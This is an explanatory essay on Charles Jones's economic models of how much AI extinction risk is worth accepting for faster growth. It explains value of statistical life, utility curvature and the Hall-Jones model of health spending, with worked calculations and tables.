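# Why extra years of life keep their value as incomes rise, and how this raises the tolerable risk of catastrophe from AI

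## The question and the terms it needs

Economists can measure two kinds of improvement in a person's life, more consumption each year and more years of life. In standard economic models, extra consumption adds less and less well-being as a person gets richer, but an extra year adds a full year's worth of well-being however rich the person is. This difference affects how much a rich country should spend on health. More recently, it has entered the debate about how much danger a society should accept in return for a powerful new technology.

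In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that might speed up innovation so much that incomes grow by something like 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. The same AI might also kill everyone, and the two possibilities may well come together. In the version of his model most relevant here, the danger arises only once, when society adopts the technology, and every human dies with probability δ. If they survive, the danger is over and people enjoy the faster growth from then on. Jones asks how large a δ is worth accepting.

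The answer turns out to depend heavily on whether AI also helps people live longer. In one of Jones's main cases the highest acceptable risk rises from about 5% to about 29% if AI halves death rates as well as speeding up growth. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a life lasts 100 years and each year holds 10 units of well-being, or 1,000 in all. AI makes everyone many times richer, but people were comfortable already, so a year now holds 11 units and a life 1,100. Gambling on that prize makes sense only if the chance of survival times 1,100 comes to more than 1,000, which rules out any risk above about 9%. Now let AI also double the length of life. A life holds 2,200 units, and the gamble makes sense at any risk below about 55%. Jones's explanation is that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, whereas riches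 have to pass through a limit on how good a year can get. (His own figures are lower than these invented ones largely because he gives distant years less weight.)

Jones uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, which would leave no survivors to rebuild. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the decision about AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who must weigh the risk of dying on the operating table against the risk of leaving the disease alone. The comparison captures the one-time nature of the risk well, but it captures less well who is taking it. A patient consents to surgery, and Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom writes nothing about consent and leaves future generations out of the calculation.

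### Utility, gambles and the planner

Economists call well-being utility. Flow utility is the well-being a person gets from one year of life at a given level of consumption, and marginal utility is how much a little more consumption adds to that well-being. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones explains that an extra thousand dollars means a great deal to someone poor and much less to someone rich. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Jones ask whether someone already well off would value a third car or another year of life more.

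In these models, the best choice under uncertainty is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Somebody leaving the house might rate a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a soaking at 2. With a 30% chance of rain, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so taking it is better. Combined with falling marginal utility, this rule makes people cautious about money. A person with $40,000 a year who bets half of it on a fair coin toss could win the dollars between $40,000 and $60,000 or lose those between $20,000 and $40,000. The dollars they could lose are more useful to them than the ones they could win, so they are better off declining the bet.

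Jones wants to know what is best for society as a whole, so the model includes a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by adding up their expected well-being and picking the option with the largest total. A parent does something similar on a small scale when deciding whether the family should move to a city with better pay but worse air.

The planner sees no difference between the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, because each individual faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones himself points this out, and many people will find it odd because they feel that the chance of losing everybody is much worse. A planner who shared that feeling would accept less risk than the one in the model.

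### Death rates, statistical lives and the future

The mortality rate, m, is the yearly probability of death. If it is the same at every age, life expectancy is 1/m. Café glasses roughly follow this pattern. If one glass in ten breaks every year, whether new or old, the average glass lasts ten years. Jones assumes a mortality rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years; cutting the rate to 0.5% doubles life expectancy to 200. Hall and Jones also start from a constant mortality rate in their study of health spending, and call the assumption "simple but unrealistic". Under a constant 1% rate, more than a third of people would live past 100, and about one in seven past 200. Real death rates start low and climb steeply with age, which makes a considerable difference to how many years halving them would add.

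To compare years of life with money, economists look at what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If a man would pay $500 to escape a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying, he values his life, in this sense, at $500,000. Dan Usher (1973), in *An Imputation to the Measure of Economic Growth*, distinguishes this value from the money a family would need to be as well off financially after a death, which is a question for an insurance company. He also distinguishes it from whether the rest of the community would be richer or poorer without the person. Economists had often valued lives by lost earnings, but Usher objected that this would make the lives of housewives and old people worthless, although they plainly want to go on living.

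The resulting sum is called the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency uses it to weigh new regulations. The agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with a group of 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 to cut the risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the VSL, but nobody in the group has agreed to die for it. Usher makes the same point with butter, whose price of 25 cents a pound does not mean that anyone would pay $20,000 to eat forty tons of it.

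US government agencies also use a figure of roughly ten million dollars, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article on Jones's recent work. Jones turns it into a value for a single year. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so each is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value of a year of life, v(c), is about six years' worth of consumption. The economist William Nordhaus used to ask friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. Over that century American incomes rose about sevenfold and life expectancy went from under 50 to 77. *Life and growth* recounts that Nordhaus concluded the two changes were about equally valuable.

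This evidence concerns much smaller risks than Jones's question does. The EPA deals with changes in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, while the planner has to judge risks of several percent or more. The link between them is theoretical: if people follow the expected utility rule, a 10% chance of death is exactly ten thousand times as bad as a 1-in-100,000 chance, and their behaviour towards the small risk can be used to work out how bad the large one is. Anyone who doubts that people's attitudes scale up in proportion has a reason to doubt the results, whatever they think about AI.

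The remaining term is discounting, which means giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. Most people would rather have a week's holiday this summer than the same week in ten years, partly from impatience, which economists call time preference, and partly because they may not be alive in ten years. Sherwin Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, showed that a risk of death enters the formulas in the same way as impatience, by raising the rate at which future years lose weight. Jones's planner also counts births, because they add people who will enjoy the later years. The effective discount rate in his model is time preference minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. At an effective rate of 2%, a year of life fifty years from now counts for about 37% of a year today. At 1% it counts for about 61%. An AI that lowers death rates reduces the effective rate, so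 it also gives the distant future more weight in the planner's sum.

### Why the level of utility matters when people can die

In most of economics, choices depend on differences in utility, not on its level. A shopper who rates a coat at 6 and a pair of shoes at 5 buys the coat, and would still buy it if the ratings were 26 and 25. An economist can therefore add any constant to the whole scale without changing any prediction about what people buy.

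This stops being true once death is one of the possible outcomes, because only the living receive the constant. Suppose a worker can choose between a safe job and a better-paid one with an extra 1% chance of death. If death has a utility of zero, a year in the safe job 10 and a year in the dangerous job 10.2, the dangerous job has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10.2, or about 10.1, so the worker takes it. If we add 20 to every year of life and leave death at zero, the safe job has a utility of 30 and the dangerous one 0.99 × 30.2, or about 29.9, so the worker turns it down. The higher wage adds 0.2 to a year of life in both cases, but dying now means losing about 30 instead of about 10.

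Rosen set this out formally for a person without heirs. Let p be the probability of survival, a(c) the utility of a survivor who consumes c, and M the utility that goes with being dead. Expected utility is then

p·a(c) + (1 − p)·M.

Subtracting M from the utility of both states turns the expression into p·u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M. Both versions rank every gamble in the same order, so an economist can set the utility of death to zero. This zero is a convention, like the zero on the Celsius scale, and implies nothing about what death is like. The meaningful quantity is u(c), the difference in utility between being alive at consumption c and being dead.

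In a one-period world where the chance of death is small to begin with, cutting that chance by a small amount Δ adds u(c)·Δ to expected utility. Each dollar spent on the cut reduces utility by the marginal utility of a dollar, u′(c), so the most a person will pay is about Δ·u(c)/u′(c). Adding a constant to utility raises u(c) but leaves u′(c) unchanged, which increases this amount. Economists can therefore use what people actually pay to estimate the constant. Jones chooses it so that a year of life in his model is worth six years of consumption.

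Setting the utility of death to zero creates a complication at very low consumption. If u(c) is negative, death is the better state in the model, and Rosen found that odd behaviour begins at consumption somewhat above that point. A very poor person who prefers life to death could still raise his expected utility by accepting a higher risk of dying in exchange for higher consumption if he survives. In Jones's terms, this happens when a year of life is worth less than one year of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, well above that threshold.

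### Where the argument comes from

Thomas Schelling (1968), in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, observed that the public will send money to prolong the life of one sick girl, but that few will "drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks" over a slight rise in preventable deaths. He introduced the term "value of statistical life" and asked what people would pay to reduce small risks, hoping to avoid the moral problem of pricing anybody's life. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces that problem to a bombing study that the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, finished in 1950. The study gave no weight to the lives of aircrews, which infuriated the US Air Force. Usher then brought longer lives into the measurement of economic growth, using a lifetime utility that adds up the utility of each year. Rosen worked out what risks at different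 ages are worth and why the level of utility matters. Many numerical studies before and after Rosen's work had no constant term in their utility functions, which confined them to cases where marginal utility falls slowly. Hall and Jones added the constant, which allowed marginal utility to fall fast while life stayed better than death. They could then explain why countries spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the 2023 paper, applies the same reasoning to extinction.

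Jones offers the models as a way to see which forces matter, and says they cannot settle whether to stop AI. He describes the yearly extinction risks in his simplest model as "completely made up". In the model with longer lives, he solves for a risk cutoff instead of estimating the danger. This cutoff, δ*, is the one-time probability of extinction at which the planner is indifferent between using AI and never using it, and anyone with an estimate of the actual danger can compare it with δ*. He told SIEPR that none of his results are predictions or prescriptions. He also does not treat a high cutoff as a reason to be relaxed about the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same $10 million value of life to prevention and finds that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the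 scenarios he considers there, it makes sense to spend at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

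## Why extra consumption adds less and less

How much danger a society should accept for faster growth depends on how much better a very rich life is than a comfortable one. Jones describes this with a formula that economists also use to study saving, investment and work. It gives flow utility at consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1,

where log is the natural logarithm. The constant ū makes life better than death, and the curvature γ sets how fast the usefulness of an extra dollar falls. Marginal utility in this formula is u′(c) = c^(−γ), so each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as useful if γ is 1, a quarter as useful if γ is 2, and an eighth as useful if γ is 3.

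### Where the ceiling comes from

Well-being can grow without limit even when marginal utility falls. Suppose γ is 1 and a person's consumption doubles twice. The second doubling brings twice as many dollars as the first, each half as useful, so it adds the same amount of well-being (about 0.69 units). Every later doubling adds that amount too, however rich the person gets. If γ is 2, the second doubling brings twice as many dollars, each a quarter as useful, so it adds half as much as the first. Starting from a consumption of 1, the doublings add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1.

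The algebra agrees. When γ is above 1, the exponent 1−γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) equals 1/c^(γ−1), and the divisor 1−γ is negative as well. The formula becomes

u(c) = ū − 1/((γ−1)·c^(γ−1)).

When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Utility therefore rises towards a ceiling of ū without ever reaching it. If γ is below 1, the exponent is positive and utility grows without limit. At γ = 0.5, for instance, utility is ū + 2√c.

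### What a year of life is worth

To compare a year of life with consumption, Jones divides the utility of the year by the utility of a year's worth of extra consumption, with every dollar valued like the last one the person spends:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

Since u′(c) is c^(−γ), the denominator is c^(1−γ). Dividing ū by it gives ūc^(γ−1), and dividing the other term of u(c) by it leaves 1/(1−γ), which is the same as −1/(γ−1). So

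v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1).

In the logarithmic case the denominator is 1, so v(c) is ū + log c. If utility started at zero and every dollar added the same amount, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth what the person consumed in it. Normally v is higher, because a person who dies also loses the first dollars, which buy food and shelter and are more useful than the last.

Jones's figure of 6 for the average American ($10 million spread over 40 remaining years, at $40,000 of consumption a year) is a fairly rough estimate. Jones's later paper on how much to spend on prevention uses consumption of $56,000 a year. At that level, $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each remaining year. Dividing by 40 also gives every remaining year equal weight. If later years are discounted, each year must be worth more before discounting for the total to reach $10 million.

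With today's consumption set at 1, the condition v(1) = 6 determines ū. At γ = 2, the condition is ū − 1 = 6, so ū is 7, and even infinite consumption would raise a year's well-being only from 6 to 7, a gain of one sixth. At γ = 3, the condition is ū − 1/2 = 6, so the ceiling is 6.5 and infinite consumption would add only one twelfth. With log utility, ū is 6 and well-being has no ceiling, but it rises slowly with consumption. To double the well-being in a year, the average American would need to consume about 400 times as much, or $16 million a year.

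| | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ū | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Utility of a year today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility if consumption doubles | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| Utility at infinite consumption | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |
| v(c) today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| v(c) if consumption doubles | 6.69 | 13 | 25.5 |

At γ = 2, doubling consumption makes a year of life only about 8% better, but it raises the year's value from 6 years of consumption to 13, or from $240,000 to just over $1 million. Most of that increase occurs because each dollar is now a quarter as useful, so people would give up far more dollars for another year.

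### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Jones's simplest model, the danger grows with use. Society chooses to run the AI for T years, and each year raises consumption at a rate g of 10% and brings a risk h of extinction of 1%. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times what it was, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). Jones also assumes that all the growth and danger arrive immediately, and that the survivors then consume the higher amount forever. T is therefore closer to a measure of how intensively society uses the AI than to a length of time.

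The planner picks the T that makes e^(−hT)·u(c) as large as possible. Running the AI a little longer costs h·u(c) in expected well-being, because everyone might die, and gains g·c·u′(c), because everyone who survives is richer. Dividing both by u′(c)·c turns the comparison into a simple rule: keep going as long as h·v(c) is below g, and stop when

v(c) = g/h.

Population and the discount rate cancel out of the calculation. According to the summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, the planner weighs lost lives against the gain from growth. A larger population or a lower discount rate increases both in the same proportion.

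With 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/h is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, so the expected loss from the first year of AI is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%. The planner therefore starts, and continues until v, the value of a year of life, has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility this requires 6 + log c = 10, so consumption must rise about 55-fold, compared with the roughly 18-fold rise in American GDP per head since 1870. At 10% growth a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. At γ = 2 the condition is 7c − 1 = 10, and the planner stops when consumption has risen by only 57%.

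| Curvature | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction | Utility of a year for survivors (today = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 10 |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 6.36 |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 6.19 |

The planner chooses these risks when free to stop at any time, and they are lower than the highest risk the planner would accept. If the only choice were between running the AI for 90 years and never using it, a planner with log utility would still run it, despite a total risk of 59%. A year of life would then be worth 15 units to a survivor, and a 41% chance of 15 units is slightly better than a certain 6.

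If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on. The expected loss in the first year is then 2% of 6, or 12% of a year's consumption, while the gain is still only 10%. Running the AI longer doesn't help, because v rises as people get richer, which makes each further year less worthwhile than the one before. This holds for all three curvatures because Jones sets v at 6 today in every case. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year.

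Because the switch is so sharp, the result depends heavily on the calibration. If v today were 4.5, as the later consumption figure implies, a planner with log utility facing the 2% yearly risk would run the AI for five years and accept a total risk of nearly 10%. The decision also depends on how much a person consumes. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept the 2% yearly risk, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse even 1%. People also differ in their attitudes to risk, and Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

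### What supports a curvature near 2

Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the tolerable chance of extinction from one in three to one in 25. Hall and Jones use 2 as their main value, which they consider consistent with research on saving, asset prices and labour supply.

Saving behavior helps to estimate γ because people who expect to be richer later have less use for an extra dollar then, and need a good return to put money aside. In the standard model, the return equals the rate of time preference (how much people favor the present over the future) plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. Hall and Jones assume a return of 6% and growth of about 2.1% a year. If γ is 2, growth accounts for 4.2 points of the return and leaves 1.8 for time preference, which is plausible. If γ is 3, growth alone would require a return of 6.2%, so people would have to care more about the future than about the present.

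Asset prices suggest higher values for curvature, because investors demand a large extra return for holding shares, which tend to do badly in bad times, when an extra dollar is most useful. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that measure attitudes to risk separately from attitudes to spending now or later. They found that published estimates are too high on average because of publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more easily than others. After they corrected for this bias, the mean estimate was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

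Labour supply gives the weakest support. If the value of an extra dollar fell quickly as people got richer, they would cut their hours a lot when their wages rose. Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, found a mean estimate of γ of about 1, and showed that a γ above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply than they do when wages rise. The working-paper version, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, draws on 33 studies. Hall and Jones cite this work for a value of 2, but it puts 2 near the top of the plausible range.

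So the evidence is consistent with log utility but does not clearly favour it. Raising γ slightly above 1 changes the result a great deal. At γ = 1.5, the ceiling is 8 and the planner in the simple model accepts a total risk of about 8%, which is much closer to the result for γ = 2 than to the result for log utility. Another reason Jones prefers values above 1 is that a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

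However, no single γ works well at every level of income. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those in the least developed countries. At a fiftieth of American consumption, the formula with γ = 2 gives a utility of 7 − 50 = −43, which would make life there far worse than death, though the people who live there plainly disagree. Log utility gives about 2.1, which is at least positive. Jones fits the formula to Americans at today's incomes, and because it fails so badly for people 50 times poorer, it is hard to be confident that it holds for people 50 times richer.

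### Whether new goods could keep consumption valuable

AI might invent goods that nobody can buy today, which would make the ceiling on well-being less plausible than if getting richer only meant buying more of the goods that already exist. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society where horses are the only consumer good. Its economists would probably find that extra horses add less and less to well-being, and conclude that well-being has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with only horses, however many they had.

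In Trammell's alternative, the utility from each good has its own ceiling, and total utility is the sum across goods. At γ = 2, x units of a good yield utility of 1 − 1/x, provided x is above 1. Someone with a budget of 50 and ten kinds of goods buys 5 of each and gets 10 × (1 − 1/5) = 8. Ten times the budget raises this only to 9.8, close to the limit of 10. But if the number of kinds doubles and the budget stays at 50, the person buys 2.5 of each and gets 20 × (1 − 1/2.5) = 12. A new product raises the total ceiling only if no quantity of the old goods can substitute for it. Trammell's example of a product that doesn't is a loaf twice the usual size, since two ordinary loaves can replace it.

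In a paper abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell concludes that standard models understate the benefits of growth and overstate how far it will lead people to shift from consumption to other things, which would include health. Growth figures may not show how much better off people become. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy in which food output grows by 5% a year until somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1%. People are better off with both, but measured growth falls towards 1%. An AI that raised growth to 10% could therefore improve life by much more or much less than Jones's formula implies.

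The best reply is that the evidence on saving already includes new goods. People chose how much to save while cars, televisions and computers kept arriving, and they could expect more new goods to follow. Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, likewise finds that growth in new product groups gives people more reason to save, because it makes future dollars more useful. Suppose the part of the return that compensates for growth is 4% and consumption grows by 2% a year. An economist who ignores new goods will infer a γ of 2. If the range of goods grows by 1% a year, Trammell's model implies that consumption per good grows by only 1% and that the curvature at any one moment is 4. The estimate of 2 is lower because new goods have slowed the fall in marginal utility. An extra dollar would hold its value better than this estimate implies only if AI expanded the range of goods faster,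 relative to incomes, than past inventions did. Trammell also thinks it very plausible that people today are close to the ceiling for the goods they already have.

This reply covers the usefulness of an extra dollar, but not all the well-being that new goods bring. In Trammell's model, the ceiling on a year's well-being keeps rising as long as new kinds of goods arrive, even while marginal utility falls at the rate that savers expect. Suppose AI brought goods that would never otherwise exist and that raised a year's well-being from 6 to 12. Ignoring discounting, a planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 50% for those goods alone. If AI also doubled the length of life, total well-being would be four times as high and the limit would be 75%. Longer lives would still raise the acceptable risk, but by much less, relative to growth alone, than when a year's well-being is already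 close to its ceiling.

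## Why extra years keep adding: the Hall and Jones model of health spending

Before Jones applied this reasoning to AI, Hall and Jones used it to explain why rich countries spend more and more on health. Americans devoted 5.2% of their resources (private consumption plus government purchases) to health care in 1950, 9.4% in 1975 and 15.4% in 2000. Life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years over the same period. Many economists attributed the extra spending to new technology, such as scanners and better drugs. Jones (2005), in *More Life vs. More Goods*, replies that nobody has to buy a scanner just because it exists, and that inventing one would have little point if patients did not value it. American insurance cannot fully explain the rise either, because health's share of spending also rose in Germany, France, Japan and Britain, which finance health care very differently.

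Hall and Jones look at what people want as they get richer. A person can spend a pay rise on living better this month or on living more months. The more someone already spends each month, the less utility extra spending in that month adds, so people gradually shift their spending towards living longer.

### Twice the consumption or twice the years

In the basic version of the model, everyone faces the same mortality rate at every age, income never changes, and nobody is impatient. If x is life expectancy, the mortality rate is 1/x and the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−t/x). Adding up flow utility over all future years, with each year weighted by the chance of living to see it, gives

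lifetime utility = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t/x)·u(c) dt = x·u(c).

In the Hall and Jones model, a person's lifetime well-being is the number of years they can expect to live multiplied by their well-being in each year. When γ is above 1, well-being per year has a ceiling, but the formula sets no limit on the number of years.

At γ = 2, with today's consumption set at 1, utility per year is 6 and can never pass 7. Over a life expectancy of 100 years, lifetime utility is 600. Doubling consumption raises it by about 8%, to 650, while doubling the number of years raises it to 1,200. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 700, so a person with these preferences would rather have 17 more years at today's standard of living than unlimited consumption for the original 100.

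Log utility gives a similar answer for a single doubling of consumption, which then adds about 12%. But with log utility, a large enough rise in consumption would do as much good as doubling the length of life, which no rise could do at γ = 2.

The 100% gain follows directly from multiplying by x, which is an assumption about what makes a life good. It implies that a person's 150th year adds as much as their 30th if consumption is the same.

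### How much of its income a society should spend on health

In the model, people buy longer lives with money they could have spent on other things. Income y is split between consumption c and health spending h, which determines life expectancy x = f(h). The planner chooses the split that maximizes f(h)·u(c).

At the best division, moving one more dollar from consumption to health makes no difference. The dollar buys f′(h) extra years, each with a well-being of u(c). It also takes u′(c) of well-being out of each of the f(h) years that people were going to live anyway. So at the optimum

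f′(h)·u(c) = f(h)·u′(c).

The condition is easier to use in percentages. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%, and the model needs two of them:

- η_h = h·f′(h)/f(h), the percentage rise in life expectancy from 1% more health spending
- η_c = c·u′(c)/u(c), the percentage rise in a year's well-being from 1% more consumption

Dividing both sides of the condition by f(h)·u(c) and multiplying by h turns the left side into η_h and the right side into (h/c)·η_c. The ratio of health spending to consumption, h/c, is therefore η_h/η_c. If s is the share of income that goes to health, the same ratio is s/(1−s), and

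s/(1−s) = η_h/η_c.

The planner would split income equally between health and consumption if 1% more health spending lengthened life by the same percentage (η_h) as 1% more consumption improved it (η_c). In practice η_h is much smaller than η_c, so most income goes to consumption.

The value of a year of life, v(c), is u(c)/(u′(c)·c), which is η_c turned upside down. So η_c equals 1/v(c), and the rule becomes

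s/(1−s) = η_h·v(c).

For the average American in Jones's calibration, v is 6, so 1% more consumption makes a year only a sixth of 1% better.

Suppose a society spends 15% of its income on health and this is the right amount. Then s/(1−s) is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, and dividing by v = 6 gives an η_h of about 0.029. Now let income grow until consumption has doubled, while η_h stays the same. At γ = 2, v rises from 6 to 13, so s/(1−s) rises to about 0.38 and the health share to about 28%. Someone who began with $100, and spent $85 on consumption and $15 on health, now has $235 and spends $170 on consumption and $65 on health, more than four times the original $15. With log utility the health share would rise only to about 16%, and at γ = 3 it would reach 43%.

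This result requires the constant in the utility function. Without it, η_c would be 1−γ at every income, and the health share would stay the same as long as η_h did. The assumption that every added year counts in full matters less, because a lifetime utility of x^α·u(c), with α below 1, would only multiply the right side of the rule by α.

The share rises if v(c), which grows with income, grows faster than any fall in η_h as spending grows. Hall and Jones give the extreme case of a world where nobody could live past 100, however much they spent. Once people reached that age, η_h would be zero and health spending would stop rising.

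Better medicine does not necessarily raise the best share of income to spend on health. In the 2004 working paper, Hall and Jones consider a health function in which a given percentage rise in spending always lengthens life by the same percentage. More productive medicine then leaves η_h unchanged, so the best share stays the same. If life expectancy instead rises with the logarithm of spending, η_h falls as lives get longer, and medical progress can lower the share.

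The working paper also fits the simple model to American data for 1950 and 2000, which requires a γ of 1.71 and an η_h of about 0.044. These values imply that a year of life was worth little more than one year of consumption in 1950 and about four in 2000, and that the health share would reach nearly 30% by 2050. The γ of 1.71 is fairly close to the 2 that economists infer from saving, which is encouraging. But Hall and Jones obtained it by assuming that Americans spent the right amount on health in both years, so the good fit is not evidence that they did.

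### Fitting the full model to American data

Real death rates rise steeply with age, so the full model divides Americans into 20 five-year age groups, from 0–4 to 95–99, and follows them from 1950 to 2000. The planner pools everybody's income and gives people of all ages the same consumption, but spends different amounts on their health, depending on their age. For each group, Hall and Jones use the formula

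1/(mortality rate) = A·(z·h·w)^θ,

where h is health spending per person, z is how much a dollar of health care achieves, and w covers everything else that affects mortality, such as education and pollution. A is a constant for each age group. The exponent θ is the elasticity for that group: if θ is 0.3, then 1% more spending cuts the mortality rate by about 0.3%. The formula leaves out accidents and murders, which health spending does not explain.

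Spending, technology and education all increased over these fifty years while mortality fell, so we cannot tell from the trends alone which of them caused the fall. Hall and Jones therefore assume that medical technology and spending together account for two thirds of the fall, and everything else for one third. On average across the age groups, this works out at 35% for technology, 32% for the growing share of income spent on health, and 33% for other causes.

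The evidence that technology and spending account for two thirds of the fall in mortality is mixed. Many studies find that extra medical spending does little for health, which suggests that other causes matter more. But some treatments clearly work, and an early study attributed 40% of the fall in deaths from heart disease between 1968 and 1976 to specific medical treatments. Hall and Jones concede that "it would be a stretch to say there is a consensus", and also run a version in which technology and spending account for only half of the fall in mortality. In *Accounting for the Rise of Health Spending and Longevity*, Fonseca, Michaud and colleagues (2021) used a different model and attributed half of the gain in life expectancy between 1965 and 2005 to technological progress alone. This makes two thirds look reasonable, although they explain the growth in spending by more generous insurance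 as well as higher incomes.

The main version of the model sets preferences using γ = 2 and a VSL of $3 million for people in their late thirties in 2000. Published estimates at the time ranged from about $2 million to $9 million. The main version implies that health spending in 2000 was about right, but with a VSL of $5 million, the best health share for that year would have been 28%, almost double what Americans actually spent. Since the higher VSL is equally defensible, the main version's result is weak evidence that spending was about right.

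Jones's calculations about AI use a VSL of $10 million, which is more consistent with $3 million than it looks. When γ is 2, the value of life grows roughly twice as fast as consumption. If consumption grew by 2% a year, a VSL of $3 million in 2000 would have passed $7 million by 2023, before counting inflation.

Another version of the model lets health improve each year of life as well as add years. In surveys comparing illness with perfect health, which counts as 1, a year of life is rated 0.94 at age 20 and 0.73 at age 65. From these ratings and a γ of 2, Hall and Jones calculate that a 65-year-old would give up 82% of her consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old. If that seems implausibly high, γ = 2 may undervalue consumption, at least when people have to give up so much of it.

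### The projections and the evidence on income

Hall and Jones ran nine versions of the full model, with incomes growing by 2.31% a year until 2050. The best share to spend on health in 2050 ranged from 23% to 45%, and was above 30% in most versions. Jones later gave 33% for the main version. Actual health spending had reached 18.4% of GDP by 2025, according to *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, a summary of official figures by CRFB, an American budget watchdog.

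The lowest figure, 23%, comes from a version with γ = 1.01, which is almost log utility. In this version the best share falls over time. A year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, but only slowly, and the falling effectiveness of health spending outweighs this. Spending becomes less effective partly because, as people live longer, more of them reach ages at which medicine does little to reduce mortality. A share that falls to 23% by 2050 must have been higher in 1950, when Americans actually spent about 5%. So if rising incomes drove health spending up, its history is better explained by a γ well above 1.

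There is good reason to doubt that rising incomes caused much of the growth in health's share of spending. If health spending grows faster than income because people are getting richer, a 1% rise in income should raise health spending by more than 1%. Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Income and Health Spending*, tested this in the southern United States between 1970 and 1990. When world oil prices rose, areas with large oil reserves became richer than their neighbours for reasons that had nothing to do with health. Hospital spending in these areas rose by only about 0.7% for each 1% rise in income, and the top of the margin of error was 1.1%. Even at 1.1%, rising incomes would explain at most half a percentage point of the 11-point increase in health's share of American GDP between 1960 and 2005.

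Comparing areas of the South during an oil boom may miss some of the ways growth raises health spending. When a whole country gets richer, companies may invent new treatments and the government may expand public insurance, and neither would show up in a local comparison. Acemoglu and colleagues cannot rule out such effects but doubt they are large. They also point out that American health institutions shaped their result, so it does not directly test whether people have the preferences Hall and Jones describe. Insurance may hide those preferences, since a patient whose insurer decides what to cover cannot easily spend more when his income rises.

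The oil study therefore weakens the explanation of past spending more than it weakens the claim about what longer life is worth. The model describes how much a planner ought to spend, and people may spend more or less than that. In The Incidental Economist's *Counterpoint*, a health economist finds it plausible that richer people should spend a growing share of their income on health, but will not call such high spending optimal when health care has so many market failures. The argument about AI depends on the claim about what longer life is worth, not on whether Americans spent the right amount on health care. But it loses some support if rising incomes did not cause the rise in health spending, because we can then infer little about γ from that rise.

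### Why more spending buys so few extra years

In the main version of the model, the best share of resources to spend on health roughly doubles by 2050, but life expectancy rises only from 76.9 years in 2000 to about 81.5. The other versions give nearly the same life expectancy, whether the planner spends a quarter of all resources on health or almost half.

In the model, an extra year of life always adds a full year's well-being, however long people already live, but each extra year costs more to produce than the last. In the example where consumption doubled, health spending rose more than fourfold. With an η_h of 0.029, this lengthened life by only about 4%, from 77 years to a little over 80. The planner still considers the money well spent, because by then each year of life is worth 13 years of consumption.

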